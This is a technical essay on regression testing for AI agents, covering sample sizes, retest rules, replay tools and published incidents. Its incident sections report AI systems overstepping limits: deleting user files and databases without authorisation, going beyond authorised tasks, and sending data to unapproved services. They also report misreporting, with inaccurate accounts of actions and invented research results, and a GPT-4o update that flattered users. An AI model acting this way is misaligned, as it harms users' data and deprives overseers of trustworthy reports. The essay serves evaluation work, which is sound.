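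Small changes still take many runs to detect. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on the 500 software problems in SWE-bench Verified. Each agent went through the whole benchmark ten times, and its highest and lowest scores were 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart. In some cases the standard deviation was above 1.5 points even with the temperature at zero. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points and the same error rates as before, developers would need ten passes through the benchmark, or 5,000 runs, for each version to detect a 2-point drop, and 39 passes to detect a 1-point drop. These agents used older, weaker models than GPT-6 Astra, so developers should measure the variation in their own agent before using either figure.

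A reasonable plan for the critical tier is to use most runs on different scenarios, with one or two runs each, because there may be an untested situation in which the agent always fails. A few important scenarios should get dozens of runs, because a wrongful deletion that happens in one run out of 20 would probably not show up in two runs.

### What changes with 200 tests?

When each of 200 tests passes 99% of the time, all 200 pass in only about 13% of rounds (0.99^200), so a gate that requires every test to pass would block an unchanged agent about 87% of the time. Developers would soon learn to rerun the suite until it passed, which would defeat the purpose of the gate.

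One solution is to set an alarm for six or more total failures in a round, since an unchanged agent would have that many in only 1.6% of rounds. But the total doesn't distinguish five bad drafts from five wrongful deletions. Developers should count failures separately for each tier and keep strict minimum pass rates for the highest-risk tiers.

A similar problem occurs when developers compare the old and new versions on each scenario. With 200 comparisons and a 5% false alarm rate, an unchanged agent would produce ten false alarms on average. Bhardwaj uses the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which limits the chance of even one false alarm to 5%. Developers calculate how likely each drop would be if nothing had changed, then sort these probabilities from lowest to highest. The drop with the lowest probability counts as a regression only if that probability is at most 0.05/200, or 0.00025. The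 limit for the next is 0.05/199, and so on until a probability exceeds its limit.

The stricter limits require more runs. To detect a fall from 90% to 80% in one scenario out of 200, developers would need about 567 runs of that scenario per version instead of 215, or more than 113,000 runs per version for the whole suite. Pooling the scenarios by tier and making only four comparisons would require about 311 runs per tier, or 1,244 per version. But a regression in one scenario may not show up in a tier's average, so comparing groups of related scenarios, as Muse and colleagues propose, is a reasonable compromise.

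Floors don't need this correction to keep out dangerous agents. Zhang and colleagues apply the established principle that no correction is needed when a new version has to pass every test. For example, a version whose deletions are too dangerous can ship only if it passes the deletion test, and it has at most a 5% chance of that, however many other tests there are.

Zero-failure tests can reject good agents. If the shop's agent failed at only a tenth of the acceptable rate for each of its four actions, it would have only a 30% chance of passing all four tests. Allowing two failures in each test would raise this to 90% but roughly double the runs. For deletions, the shop might prefer to keep the zero-failure limit and investigate each failure.

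### Can developers get the same evidence with fewer runs?

The shop's four zero-failure tests add up to 4,909 runs. Bhardwaj estimates that a complex run with a leading model costs $5 to $15, so one round would cost about $25,000 to $74,000. AgentAssay claims to cut that cost by 78% to 100% with the same statistical guarantees.

Bhardwaj's experiments used 7,605 runs with five models in online shopping, customer support and programming. They cost $227 in total, about 3 cents per run. The runs were short, averaging between 106 and 561 tokens depending on the model, so they are weak evidence about agents that work through dozens of steps.

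The framework's main proposal is to summarise each run as a behavioural fingerprint, 14 numbers that cover features such as which tools the agent used, how many steps it took and how long its answer was. A statistical test then compares the old version's fingerprints with the new version's. In principle, a fingerprint gives more information about each run than a pass or fail result.

In the results, tests that use fingerprints have a "power" of 0.86, while ordinary pass/fail tests have a power of zero. Power normally means the chance of detecting a real regression. But the pass rate stayed at 100% for every model and setting, so the pass/fail tests had no drop in success to detect, and zero was the correct result. The 0.86 measures how often the fingerprints detected a change in behaviour. A new version that writes shorter replies or uses fewer steps would also have a different fingerprint,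 and might be better.

Bhardwaj hadn't yet completed experiments with deliberately planted regressions, the ones that could show whether fingerprints detect harm. Bhardwaj also reports inconsistent power figures, with both 0.86 and 0.79 for the fingerprint method and both 0.94 and 0.98 for the full system. The design calls for 25 repetitions of a 100-run test on ten combinations of model and setting. That would take 25,000 runs, over three times the study's total, so the repetitions must have reused many of the same runs.

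The sequential test saved 78% of the runs by stopping after 22 every time instead of running all 100. The number didn't vary because the agent never failed, so it always reached the passing score after the same number of runs. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much the test would save for an agent that sometimes fails.

Some of the stated sample sizes don't match the formulas beside them. For a 10-point drop from 90%, Bhardwaj gives about 100 runs in one place and 109 in another, but the formula cited for both gives about 190. Comparing one version with a fixed standard would take about 100 runs (102 by calculation). The sequential test should need about 54 runs on average to detect a fall in the pass rate to 80%, not the stated 34.

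Bhardwaj also recommends a limit of 30 runs per scenario for routine checks and considers that enough to detect drops of 15 percentage points or more. According to the formula for comparing versions, 30 runs would catch a drop from 90% to 75% slightly less than half the time. Catching it 90% of the time would take 106 runs.

The 100% saving comes from analysing recordings of earlier runs instead of running the agent again. Recordings can show that an agent once broke a rule, or that no test has ever used a particular tool, but not how a new model will behave, because that model didn't produce them. By Bhardwaj's own theorem, a regression test needs new runs of the new version.

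Another proposed way to reduce the number of runs is to give the sequential test a head start based on the old version's results. The test's error rates then hold only if the two versions' pass rates are close, which is what the test is supposed to measure. For a critical action, a good record from the old version should not reduce the evidence required from the new one.

Developers can still reuse recordings of the old version as the baseline, which halves the number of new runs in a comparison. But something else may have changed since then, such as the provider's servers or a website that the agent reads. *Contain, Conform, Compare* avoids this problem by running the old version again alongside each new one. To save runs, developers can instead rerun a sample of the baseline and reuse the remaining recordings only if the results still match.

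## What must be retested after a model, prompt or tool changes?

The shop's full suite takes 4,909 runs, too many to repeat whenever someone rewords a sentence in the agent's instructions. In conventional software, a program can record which lines of code each test executes, so a developer who edits one line can rerun only the tests that execute it. An agent's model and instructions affect every run, so developers can't narrow down the tests this way for most changes. They have to judge what a change could break and how much harm that would do.

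### What each kind of change can break

A new model version can alter anything the agent does, and the agent's average score can rise even as it gets worse at some tasks. Muse and colleagues compared a coding agent before and after a move from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.5. The agent solved 76.8% of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified after the move, up from 71.4%, but it did worse on seven of the 52 groups into which the researchers divided the problems.

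Prompt edits that look harmless can make an agent worse. The developers of mini-swe-agent, an open-source coding agent, renamed the command for submitting finished work and told the agent to submit only after it had finished reading, editing and testing. When Muse and colleagues tested the edit with a small open model, the share of solved problems fell from 56.4% to 50.6%, and 28 of 52 groups got worse. The 5.8-point drop is near the upper end of the variation that Bjarnason and colleagues measured in unchanged agents, so chance probably doesn't explain all of it.

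A tool has code and a description, which the model reads to decide when and how to call the tool. If either changes, the description may no longer match the code. For example, if the shop's payment tool switches from cents to dollars but its description doesn't, the agent will still enter 450 for a $4.50 refund, and the $500 cap won't stop the customer from getting $450.

Wider permissions can give an agent new ways to cause harm. Narrower permissions can also cause problems, because an agent that loses one tool may misuse another. Changes to retrieved data (the documents and records an agent looks up) can cause it to mix old rules with new ones. Harness settings can matter just as much. A lower step limit could end a run after the agent issues a refund but before it records the payment, and a new automatic retry could refund the customer twice.

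### A change table for the shop

The table below suggests how much to retest after each change. A quick check consists of direct tests of the tools and blocks, replays of past incidents and a few dozen live runs. A partial rerun repeats the scenarios that involve the changed part and every scenario that tests a floor. The full suite covers all of a tier's scenarios, with the number of runs that tier needs.

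| Change | Drafts (low) | Store credit (medium) | Refunds (high) | Deletions (critical) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model version or provider | Full suite | Full suite | Full suite | Full suite, plus new attacks by an outside tester |
| Prompt edit | Quick check | Partial rerun | Full suite | Full suite |
| Tool code, with the same description and inputs | Quick check | Quick check | Partial rerun | Partial rerun |
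| Tool description or inputs | Quick check | Partial rerun | Full suite | Full suite |
| New tool or wider permission | Quick check | Partial rerun | Full suite | Full suite, plus a new search for ways around the block |
| Removed tool or narrower permission | Quick check | Quick check | Partial rerun | Partial rerun |
| Routine update to retrieved documents | Quick check | Quick check | Partial rerun | Partial rerun |
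| Harness setting | Quick check | Partial rerun | Full suite | Full suite |
| No known change | Weekly quick check | Weekly quick check | Nightly quick check, monthly full suite | Nightly quick check, monthly full suite |

These are judgements, and nobody has tested whether this table catches more harm than a simpler rule. The table applies each change to all four actions because they share a model and a prompt. For example, an edit meant to make drafts friendlier could also make the agent more generous with refunds.

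That means each prompt edit requires 4,192 runs for refunds and deletions together. The shop could collect a week's edits and test them as one release, although developers would then have to work out which edit caused a failure. It could also give deletions to a separate agent with its own prompt, so that a change to the wording of drafts never affects deletions.

### Published rules for when to retest

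Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, proposes a frozen regression suite for products such as clinical research platforms. The suite is a small, fixed set of valuable cases that cover core tasks and earlier failures. It runs automatically after a change to the provider, the model version, the prompt templates or the method for ranking retrieved documents, or after a major update to the documents themselves. The tests check for broken requirements, such as a new factual error, a weaker refusal or a leak of private data, and don't require the new answers to match the old ones word for word.

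The framework also matches tests to the size of a change. A new provider or a wider purpose might call for the full suite and simulated attacks, while a minor prompt edit might need only selected tests and monitoring. The mini-swe-agent result is a reason to be careful about testing minor prompt edits so lightly. Zhou's triggers leave out tools and permissions, probably because the case study is an assistant that answers questions about a product. The framework sets no pass marks, and Zhou notes that nobody has evaluated it across several organisations.

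Hsu and colleagues cover the missing changes in the Agent Reliability Profile. A Profile applies to one exact deployment: the model version, harness, tools, credentials, hosting and accountable owner at a particular time. It includes an invalidation list, which names the changes that cancel its claim. These would ordinarily include:

- use in a new setting
- a new class of action with more serious consequences
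- the removal of a critical control
- new access
- new ways for agents to delegate work to one another
- a change to the model or harness that can alter tested behaviour

In one example, a bank uses an agent to investigate problem payments. When the supplier releases a new model version, the bank suspends the Profile until it has retested the agent, and its governance committee sees the suspension the same day. The suspension applies only to the evidence, so the bank still has to decide whether the agent keeps working during retesting.

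The last item on the list is hard to apply because developers often can't tell whether a change alters tested behaviour until they rerun the tests. Hsu and colleagues want Profiles to distinguish between changes that cancel a claim, changes that need a partial retest, and changes that have no effect, but they don't specify which changes belong in each category. For models and harnesses, it is safer to assume that a change matters until a test suggests otherwise.

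The draft also limits how long a claim lasts. In its two worked examples, claims expire after a month even if nothing changes. For agents built on a shared platform, a material change to the platform cancels the Profile of every agent that relies on it. To keep smaller updates from cancelling all of those Profiles too, the platform needs a precise map of which agents use which components.

### Choosing tests when time is short

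That kind of map works well for tool code. If transcripts show that only 40 scenarios ever called the payment tool, developers can start with those 40 after repairing a fault in its code. It works less well for a new tool description, because the agent may then call the tool in scenarios where it never did before.

*Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) starts from the problem that developers can't tell from a change to an agent which test questions it affects. Its method estimates the full benchmark score from past results and part of a new run. This can save money when developers want an overall score, but the study didn't measure how well the method detects regressions, and its main data come from one organisation's benchmark.

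Another approach is to select tests that the agent is likely to fail. In *Evaluating More with Less*, Asgari (2026) compared 14 ways of selecting tasks on ten agent benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, 53.0% of the tasks selected by a language model exposed failures, compared with 27.4% of tasks chosen at random. But a method that favours hard tasks may select many that both the old and new versions of the agent fail, and these reveal no regression.

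*GRASP* (2026), a method for agents that write their own skills, uses past results to choose what to retest. Before accepting a new skill, it tests the agent on a small set of tasks, up to half of which the agent previously failed and up to half of which it previously passed. The skill must fix more tasks than it breaks, and it may break only a fixed number.

The limit acts as a minimum, but a small set of tasks can still miss many failures. If a change breaks 5% of the tasks that used to pass, there is a 60% chance that ten such tasks will all still pass. This could be a cheap first filter for the shop, but it shouldn't replace the runs needed for refunds or deletions.

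### How CASPER ranks groups of tests

CASPER, the method that Muse and colleagues propose, tries to find the groups of related tests most likely to have got worse. It has five steps:

1. The old version attempts every test, and CASPER calculates ten measures of its behaviour from the transcripts. For a coding agent, these include the share of steps spent on testing and whether the agent edited the files it had read.
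2. A search program tries many ways of dividing the tests into groups. It favours groups in which the agent behaved similarly and either solved nearly every problem or nearly none.
3. After a change, the new version attempts one to four tests from each group.
4. A classifier predicts whether each group got worse, improved or stayed the same. It relies on the change in failures and the share of the group sampled, and it learned from earlier changes with known results.
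5. CASPER puts the groups it expects to be worse first, and within each category it ranks higher the groups whose behaviour changed more. Developers then investigate them in that order.

The researchers tested two model changes and two prompt changes on SWE-bench Verified. The groups contained 5 to 19 problems, and on average more than 97% of the problems in a group had the same result under the old version. With standard clustering methods, the average was 74% to 84%.

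The researchers scored each ranking by the area under a curve that plots the share of worsened groups found against the share of groups inspected. CASPER scored 0.47 to 0.61, while random order scored 0.40 to 0.45. With one test per group, CASPER improved on random order by 8% to 34%, depending on the change. With four tests per group, it improved by 37% to 46%. The largest gain, 49%, came with three tests per group after the first prompt change.

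The comparison favours CASPER, because it used data from the new version's attempts at some problems and the random order didn't. Four tests from each of 52 groups is 208 runs, over 40% of the full suite. A fairer comparison would be with a ranking of groups by their failures in those same runs, which would show whether the behavioural measures add anything.

The researchers also tried 12 variants of CASPER. For each change and sample size, they chose the best variant using the same data as the comparison and reported its result. For the move from Sonnet to Opus with three tests per group, the worst variant scored 0.37, below the 0.41 for random order. A developer who must choose a variant in advance might therefore see a smaller benefit.

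The study's definition of a regression is also sensitive to chance, because a group of problems counted as worse if even one more problem failed. A group that the old version had solved completely could only stay the same or get worse. An unchanged agent would probably show some "regressed" groups if it were run again, but the study didn't check this. It also tested only coding agents and didn't test changes to tools or retrieved data.

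CASPER doesn't account for harm, so it could rank a group of badly worded drafts above a group of wrongful deletions. The shop could use it to decide which draft and store credit scenarios to examine first, while still running the full set of deletion scenarios whenever the change table requires it.

### Replaying a recorded failure

A developer who changes ordinary code often doesn't need to run the whole agent again. The tool Chronicle (Chawla and Koul, 2026) turns a recording of a failed run into a test. In one example, a user asks an agent to sell about $1,000 worth of shares. The agent passes 1,000 to the trading tool as the quantity, and the tool sells 1,000 shares worth about $190,000.

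A test of the repair works as follows:

1. Developers mark the points where the agent calls a model, calls a tool or chooses its next step. Chronicle records the input and output each time the agent reaches one of these points.
2. After the failure, a developer adds a limit on the value of a trade to the tool's code.
3. Chronicle replays the run and supplies the model's original request to sell 1,000 shares from the recording, without calling the model.
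4. It then runs the new tool code on that request and lets the agent continue from there.
5. The test passes if the tool refuses the sale. If the agent calls a recorded step more or fewer times than it originally did, the replay stops with an error, and the developer has to make a new recording.

Chawla and Koul call this cut-point replay. A full replay supplies every output from the recording, so it can test only the code between the marked points. In this example, a full replay would return the original sale even after the repair, because the new tool code would never run.

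The researchers tried Chronicle on six recorded failures, including an email sent to too many people and the deletion of a production file. In all six, the cut-point test failed with the faulty tool and passed with the repaired one. Full replay failed with both versions of the tool.

They then made 192 small changes to the repaired tools, such as replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". Cut-point tests detected 51, and full replay detected none. Of the 141 that cut-point tests missed, 110 made no difference for the recorded input, and 31 affected only details that the tests did not check, such as a status label. None of the missed changes allowed the recorded unsafe action.

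The 110 changes show the main weakness of a single recording. If someone accidentally raised the shop's refund cap from $500 to $5,000, a replay of a $12,000 refund would still pass because $12,000 exceeds both caps. Developers should therefore turn each recorded failure into several tests, including amounts just above and below the limit.

The results are also limited because simple programs with fixed responses stood in for the language models. They show that the replay mechanism works, but not how well it reproduces a real agent's failures. Each of the six agents took only three steps, with no loops or retries. Replaying the suite took 3.6 milliseconds, but with a real model, the last step of each test would need a live call unless developers replayed that step from the recording too.

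Replay suits code changes because the recorded request is still a realistic input for the new code. But the old model generated that request, and a new model might not make the same one. Developers could run the new model from the middle of an old transcript, but it might never have reached that point by itself.

Chronicle returns recorded tool results in their original order, so a new model that looked up customer B first could receive customer A's record. The check on the number of calls wouldn't detect this. To test a new model, developers need working tools in a test environment.

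### From a proposed change to a full release

Before testing a change, developers should pin everything else to an exact version or setting, including the model, harness and tools. Otherwise they may blame the wrong change for a failure. For example, a sample script in Anthropic's guide for teams using its coding agent, Claude Code, installs the current version of Claude Code for every test. If a test fails after a prompt edit, the cause could be a Claude Code update from the same day.

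With the versions fixed, developers need a baseline from the old version on the same scenarios. They can then test the new version, starting with replays and direct tests of tools, which are the cheapest and take seconds. A few dozen live runs of the most dangerous actions should come next, because if one fails, developers may not have to pay for the remaining tests. If a change causes 5% of deletions to go wrong, 60 deletion runs have a 95% chance of revealing the problem before the shop pays for thousands more.

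Anthropic recommends running the suite on a schedule and after any change to the agent's configuration, and reviewing any change that lowers the pass rate before that change takes effect. In an invented example, an insurer's developer shortens the coding agent's instructions and removes a seemingly unnecessary line that forbids logging the contents of responses. Another control already keeps fields labelled as personal data out of the logs, but without the line the agent logs a free-text field that contains a customer's name and phone number. One of the task's five checks fails, and the developer restores the line.

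After comparing the new version with the baseline and checking the floors, the shop can release it to a small share of users. For high-risk uses, Zhou recommends a shadow deployment first, in which the new version receives real requests but nobody acts on its output. This is especially useful for rare actions, since a release to 5% of customers would cover about five of the busier shop's 100 monthly deletions, while a shadow deployment could cover all 100. Shadow deployment works best for testing the agent's first decision, because if the new version asks the customer a question that the old one didn't, it won't get an answer.

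A limited release reduces damage more reliably than it finds rare faults. If the new version handles 5% of the shop's 1,000 monthly refunds, it handles 50 a month. If it sent 2% of refunds to the wrong person, the shop would expect one wrong refund that month, instead of 20 with a full release, but would have about a one in three chance of seeing no mistakes.

Zhou also recommends deciding before the release begins which conditions would stop it. The shop might stop the release after a single misdirected refund, or when employees have to rewrite noticeably more drafts than before. If the team waits until problems appear to set these conditions, it may be tempted to explain the problems away.

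To roll back, developers need the old model, prompt, tools and settings together, because the old prompt may not work with a new tool. They should rehearse the rollback while the old model is still available from its provider. Rolling back the agent doesn't reverse what it has done, so the shop also needs someone to recover mistaken refunds and restore deleted accounts.

Every incident should become a test scenario. Anthropic suggests that the team responsible for the incident write the test and keep it in the suite permanently. It also recommends tracking how long this takes, and comparing how many regressions are found by tests with how many are found in real use. If most appear first in real use, the suite is missing important cases, however high its pass rate.

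### When the provider changes the model

Some developers can't pin the model, because the provider updates it under the same name. They can still run a small, fixed set of scenarios every night and compare the results with earlier recordings.

Suppose an update the day after the shop's monthly test causes the agent to get 5% of refunds wrong. By the next monthly test, the agent could have made about 50 wrong refunds, worth $10,000. A nightly check of 60 refund scenarios would have a 95% chance of showing at least one failure on the first night, when the agent had probably made only one or two wrong refunds. But if the unchanged agent fails once in 1,000 runs, the check would also give a false alarm about one night in 17. A failure should therefore trigger a larger test, during which the shop holds new refunds for approval.

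The nightly check would use about 1,800 runs a month, more than the 1,197 in the full refund test, but it can't replace that test because 60 runs are too few to reliably detect smaller increases in the failure rate. After an unannounced update, developers can't rerun the old version for comparison, so their recordings are the only baseline.

Hsu and colleagues mention a stricter option, in which a Profile expires every few days unless someone renews it with fresh information. For critical actions, the shop could go further and withdraw the agent's permission whenever the latest test is too old. If that would disrupt the business too often, the shop needs a provider that offers fixed versions, or a model it can run on its own servers.

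### When to replace the baseline

Developers usually compare a new version with the one in use, so the baseline changes after each release and small losses can add up unnoticed. If five releases each lower the pass rate by one percentage point, the agent falls from 99% to 94%, but a suite with a few hundred runs could miss every one of those drops. Comparing the latest version with the original, using about 230 runs of each, would have a 90% chance of detecting the whole drop.

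The shop should therefore keep two baselines, the version now in use and an older release whose performance it considered acceptable. It can replace the first once a new version has passed its tests and a limited release without serious problems. The second should change only when the shop deliberately changes its standards. Limits on the failure rates of refunds and deletions should stay fixed, so that a poor release can't lower the requirement for the next one.

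A policy change can change the correct result of a test. If the shop raises its refund cap to $800, an agent that approves a valid $600 refund has followed the new policy, even though the old test would fail it. Developers should update the scenario and, where possible, run both the old and new versions of the agent on it, with the new policy given to both. They should do the same after correcting a grader.

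Anthropic advises adding new test cases as old ones stop distinguishing better agents from worse ones. That makes sense for capability tests, but a scenario that checks for unauthorised deletion should stay in the regression suite even if no version has failed it for a year. Developers can run routine draft scenarios less often and add new attacks as they learn of them.

### How the law treats updates

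Regulators in some industries also have rules about updates. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to undergo a conformity assessment, which checks them against the Act's requirements. A shop's customer-service agent would probably not count as high-risk.

Article 43(4) (reproduced by myctrl.tools) requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a "substantial modification". A change meets that definition (quoted in part by Mishcon de Reya and Sysart) if the provider didn't foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. The European Commission's *Recital 128* lists a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance.

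Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that keep learning after release, if the provider described the changes in advance and included them in the first assessment. Replacing an agent's model with a newer one doesn't clearly fit that exception. A provider might have a stronger argument under the general definition if it planned and assessed the replacement from the start.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device makers submit a predetermined change control plan for authorisation. In its guidance for AI-enabled devices, the FDA asks for a description of the planned changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan. A table of changes and required tests could form part of such a plan, but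 the maker would also have to state the pass marks in advance.

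## What have regression suites missed in practice?

In March and April 2026, Anthropic released three changes that made its coding agent, Claude Code, perform worse, even though it had tested all three beforehand. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains what the tests showed and why the problems got through. OpenAI has published a similar account of a ChatGPT update it withdrew in 2025.

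Such accounts can't show how often regression suites fail, because companies choose which failures to publish and don't know about all of them. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed four more incidents in which its AI had gone out of bounds, involving financial, medical and government data. It rated two of them "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months later, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). Regressions that a suite catches before release also rarely become public.

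### Three regressions in Claude Code

| Change | Released | Reversed or fixed | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March | 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Bug that discarded earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Prompt line that limited the length of replies | 16 April | 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

All three changes were in the harness and left the models unaltered. Developers who called the same models directly through Anthropic's API (its interface for other companies' software) were unaffected. A test suite that used the API and left out Claude Code would have missed all three changes.

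Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how long the model thinks before it acts. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results but was much faster on most tasks, so Anthropic made it the default in Claude Code. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on medium. After more complaints, Anthropic restored the higher default.

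Anthropic's internal tests did show a small loss of quality from the Claude Code change that traded quality for speed. Anthropic misjudged how much quality users would give up, which a pass rate doesn't measure. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) therefore isn't quite right to conclude that the tests caught none of the three problems behind the complaints.

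The second change was meant to save money and time when a user returned to an old session. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation so the model can see why it made earlier edits. Anthropic also keeps a temporary copy (a cache) of the processed conversation, which makes the next request cheaper. The cache expires after an hour of inactivity, and the whole conversation then has to be processed again. Anthropic therefore decided to clear the old reasoning once, when the user returned.

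After Claude Code cleared its older reasoning once, a bug made it do so again with every later request, leaving only the most recent block. The agent kept working without a record of why it had chosen its approach, so it repeated itself and picked odd tools. The repeated clearing also stopped the cache from working, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

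The faulty code got past human and automated reviewers, several kinds of automated test and Anthropic's own staff, who use Claude Code every day. The bug affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Two unrelated experiments also hid it. One ran only inside Anthropic. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so Anthropic missed it even when testing the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

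Even a test with an hour's pause could have missed the bug, because clearing the old reasoning when the user returned was correct and the first request after the pause would have looked normal. The test would have had to continue until the agent had produced at least two new blocks of reasoning, and then check that the older of the two was still there. Developers can do this without calling a model by changing the clock in a test environment and inspecting what the harness sends.

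Anthropic describes these idle sessions as a corner case. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a comment on Anthropic's post of the same name, Willison (2026) wrote that he had 11 such sessions open and probably spent more time in them than in new ones. He is an unusually heavy user, but developers can easily measure the time between messages to find out how common long pauses are before deciding whether to test them.

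A similar loss of reasoning could affect agents built on OpenAI's models. From GPT-6.2 on, OpenAI's API drops earlier reasoning if the harness has edited the conversation's history, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*. Many harnesses shorten old messages to save space. They don't need to do this in brief conversations, so developers whose suites contain only those won't see the effect.

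### Why a 3% drop was hard to see

The prompt change accompanied the release of Opus 4.7, which tends to write more than its predecessor. Anthropic told the model to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task required more detail. It tested the instruction internally for several weeks and found no regression.

After users complained, Anthropic ran ablations on a wider set of tests than before, removing one line of the prompt at a time to see what each line did. One test showed that an instruction caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction in its next release.

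Anthropic doesn't identify the test or give the number of runs. If the drop was three percentage points on a benchmark like SWE-bench Verified, it would be within the ordinary variation that Bjarnason and colleagues measured in unchanged agents. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, running the benchmark once per version would detect a 3-point drop only about 41% of the time. Raising that to 90% would take five passes, or 2,500 runs, per version.

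Repeating the original tests more times might not have helped, though, if none of them required the kind of work that the word limit harmed. A wider set of tests also produces more false alarms. With 20 independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 64%. The chance of the same test giving a false alarm for both models would be much lower, at about 5%. Anthropic also risked little by acting on uncertain evidence, since it could put the line back later.

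User complaints were also hard to interpret. Anthropic started investigating in early March but at first couldn't distinguish the reports from the usual feedback. The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline.

Transcripts can provide better evidence than complaints. InfoQ describes an independent audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that the agent had begun to edit code sooner, after less research. Her analysis couldn't prove that the product changes were responsible, since the work people gave the agent may have changed too, but a shift like that is a good reason to run more tests. Such shifts matter most for agents that work unattended. One user quoted by InfoQ pointed out that people notice poor work when they are talking to the agent,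 but in an automated process it may go unnoticed until several tasks later.

Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. More of its staff will use the exact version customers get. Changes that could reduce quality will also get a longer trial period and a gradual release.

Testing each model separately makes sense because an instruction written for one may not suit the next. Search Engine Journal reports that OpenAI advises developers moving to GPT-6.2 Astra to reconsider instructions such as "be concise", because the new model already writes more briefly. An instruction that helped with a wordy model could make its successor leave out something important.

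### The ChatGPT update that flattered users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made its responses too focused on pleasing users, which OpenAI calls sycophancy. The responses praised users, but also validated their doubts, encouraged anger and urged them to act on impulse. Although GPT-4o was being used as a chatbot rather than an agent, its release process was much like the one that agents go through.

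OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes four kinds of checks. Standard test sets covered subjects such as maths, coding and personality. Experts talked to the model. Safety tests mainly checked whether the model gave help that a malicious user could exploit and how it answered questions on sensitive subjects such as suicide. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the update to a small group of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old version.

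OpenAI's update generally did well on the standard tests, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some experts felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy, and its release process had no test for it. OpenAI's researchers were already studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model.

The A/B test was a poor safeguard against flattery because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had also introduced as a training signal. If people reward a model for agreeing with them, training on their ratings can make it more agreeable, and an A/B test that counts those ratings will then make the result look like an improvement. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, which had each seemed beneficial alone, may have combined to cause the problem. If so, testing each change separately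 would not have revealed their combined effect.

OpenAI weighed the favourable results against the testers' doubts and released the update. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. Willison thinks the biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and A/B results over the experts.

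That judgement is easier with hindsight, since testers must also have had vague doubts about updates that turned out well. A more useful response would have been to ask the testers for examples, turn them into test scenarios and compare the two versions on them before release. OpenAI has since said it will add sycophancy tests and allow problems with a model's behaviour to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative.

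### Deleted files and a warning before release

The clearest recent case involving irreversible actions is GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026. Matt Shumer, who runs an AI company, wrote that it had deleted almost all the files on his Mac. Bruno Lemos, a software engineer, reported losing his whole production database and said no earlier model had done this to him. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol users report missing files, deleted databases* (2026) cautioned at the time that no statistically reliable evidence showed the model was to blame.

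OpenAI then investigated and concluded that the incidents had mostly occurred when people gave Codex, its coding agent, full access to their computers without a sandbox (an isolated area that contains any damage), according to Mediafax's *OpenAI confirmă că GPT-5.6 a șters fișiere fără autorizare*. The model had tried to create a temporary folder by redefining `$HOME`, a variable that holds the location of the user's personal folder, and sometimes deleted the real folder by mistake. This explains Shumer's loss better than it explains a missing production database.

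OpenAI had seen signs of the broader problem before the release. It had the new model attempt real tasks sampled from an earlier, released model, a method it calls deployment simulation. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that in about 0.25% of coding tasks taken from OpenAI's own employees, GPT-5.6 Sol did something a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. The rate was higher than for GPT-5.5, but OpenAI described the absolute number as low.

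For someone who gives the agent 20 tasks a day, a rate of one in 400 means about one incident every four working weeks. A suite of 100 runs would have had a 78% chance of showing none, so detecting the problem required a large sample. But the figure combines very different mistakes, including deleting data without approval, sending sensitive data to unapproved services and inventing research results. To decide whether the model was safe to release with full access, OpenAI would have needed a separate count of irreversible deletions in that mode.

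The deletions have not been proven to be a regression. The simulation showed a rise in serious overstepping as a whole, and the user reports don't show how often earlier models deleted files under the same conditions. The 2025 Replit incident is even weaker evidence of one, because nobody has shown that a change to the agent caused it.

### When testing stopped a release

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model sometimes gave testers inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and sometimes went beyond its authorised task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" in these areas (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

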